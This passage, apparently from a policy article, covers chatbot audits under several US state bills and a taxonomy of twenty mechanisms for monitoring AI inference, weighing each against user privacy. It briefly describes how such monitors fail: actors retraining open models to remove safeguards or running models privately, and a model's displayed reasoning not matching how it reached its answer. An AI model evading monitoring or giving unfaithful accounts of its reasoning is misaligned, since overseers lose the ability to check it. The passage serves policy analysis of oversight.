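The objection is strongest against human review of every flag and weaker against an automatic helpline message, which may help someone in distress without reporting them to anyone. Human review is easier to justify when someone is planning to attack others, because a helpline message is unlikely to deter them. Lawmakers could limit that review to imminent threats. They could also require companies to publish how many conversations their staff read and how many of the flags were wrong, which SB 243's yearly report does not include.

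### Letting an outsider inspect a chatbot

Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that California Governor Newsom signed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 1119, one of two companion bills, describes annual audits. Supporters included the advocacy group Encode AI, but the Children's Advocacy Institute was among the opponents.

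An auditor could test a chatbot without reading children's conversations by opening test accounts, posing as a child in distress and recording the replies. They could also examine the chatbot's code and written procedures. These methods would work well for checking whether the chatbot displays a helpline number, but they might miss problems that arise after a real child has used it for months. To find those, an auditor might ask for a sample of stored conversations, and another party would then be reading what children wrote.

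A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly would let a state department examine a licensed chatbot's source code and models, test its responses, and audit how the company collects, uses and retains data. Most of these powers concern the system rather than its users. But if the department checked retention by opening the stored data, it could see people's conversations unless the company hid them first.

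The model bill behind New Jersey's proposal relies more on the companies themselves, which would assess the risk of harm every month and publish safety information chosen by the attorney general. Publishing totals could be enough, so the public would learn about the chatbot without seeing information about individual users.

Inspection can also protect privacy. An inspector with the powers in North Carolina's bill could check whether a company had actually deleted conversations and who had opened them. A law that gave inspectors access to deletion records but not to message text would provide much of this benefit with little loss of privacy for users.

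### Twenty ways to govern AI use

Some researchers want regulators to oversee AI use in general, not just individual products. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that existing rules for the most powerful models depend mainly on how much computation a company used to train them. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These thresholds do not count inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers a prompt.

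This leaves a gap because a model can become more capable after training. A company can let it reason for longer, have it attempt a problem many times, or connect it to tools. In Ansari's example, a task that would normally need a model trained with 10²⁶ operations might be possible for one trained with a hundredth as many, if it used more computation at inference.

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September, lists twenty mechanisms for governing inference and rates how ready each one is. Its evidence comes from documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The table groups related mechanisms, and its last column is inferred from Ansari's descriptions.

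| Mechanism | Readiness | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens, including reasoning and stored context | In use | How much a customer uses a model, but not what for |
| Recording or restricting the region where a model runs | In use | Which region handled a request |
| Verifying accounts and tracing requests | In use | Who sent a request, and its text if the log includes it |
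| Signing the actions of AI agents | In use | Which tools an agent used, possibly with the details it sent them |
| Reporting capability tests | In use | What a model can do, with no user data |
| Logging retrieved documents and citations | In use | Which sources a model consulted, which may reveal the user's subject |
| Exposing a model's reasoning | In use | The reasoning, which often repeats parts of the prompt |
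| Licensing customers and limiting their usage | In use | Who has access and how much they may use |
| Filtering outputs | In use | How often a filter blocked something, or the text if the company shares it |
| Restricting agents' actions and isolating their tools | In use | What an agent tried to do and whether the system allowed it |
| Suspending a running service | In use | Which service the company stopped |
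| Logging which parts of a model handled a request | 2–3 years | The general kind of work, such as programming |
| Attesting that a model ran in a TEE | 2–3 years | Which program ran, without the text |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation | 5–10 years | That the stated model produced the answer, without the text |
| Hardware certificates for each answer | 5–10 years | Which model and input produced an answer, possibly in scrambled form |
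| Measuring the energy used by each request | Speculative | Roughly how much computation a request needed |

The first eleven rows cover fifteen of the twenty mechanisms. Ansari rates these fifteen as currently deployable because at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology, but a regulator may not be able to rely on them. For instance, a provider's own test report may be incomplete, and the reasoning a model displays may not match how it reached its answer.

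A regulator could learn several useful facts without anyone else having to read prompts. Token counts could reveal that an account suddenly used a thousand times as much computation as before, and region records could help enforce a ban on serving a particular country. Neither would show whether a customer was designing a medicine or a weapon. A person or an automated system would have to examine the content to determine that.

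A possible compromise is to log which parts of a model handled a request. Many large models contain separate components, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. The pattern of active experts can indicate broad types of work, such as writing code or recalling facts, so a regulator could receive these categories instead of the conversations. But writing a program to repair a hospital's records may produce much the same pattern as writing one to steal them, and none of the providers currently makes these logs available to customers.

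Ansari considers attestation two to three years away because the hardware exists but the main AI services do not offer attestation for ordinary requests. In this view, companies' product decisions are the main obstacle.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. The usual statistic for agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but Ansari warns that this figure depends on a small sample and on how the calculation treats near misses. Another version of the statistic gives 0.53.

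Ansari also considers who might try to defeat each mechanism. Most work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Someone who retrains an open model can remove its built-in safeguards, and requests to a model on a private computer don't appear in a commercial provider's logs.

Privacy may constrain the monitoring of AI use more than technology does. Monitoring individual requests reveals what an AI company's users are doing, whereas monitoring a training run mostly reveals what the company is doing. Ansari finds that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the tools for it. A regulator who started with the tools already in use would mainly oversee people who rely on commercial services, such as the hospital's staff, and would see much less of anyone able to run a model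 privately.
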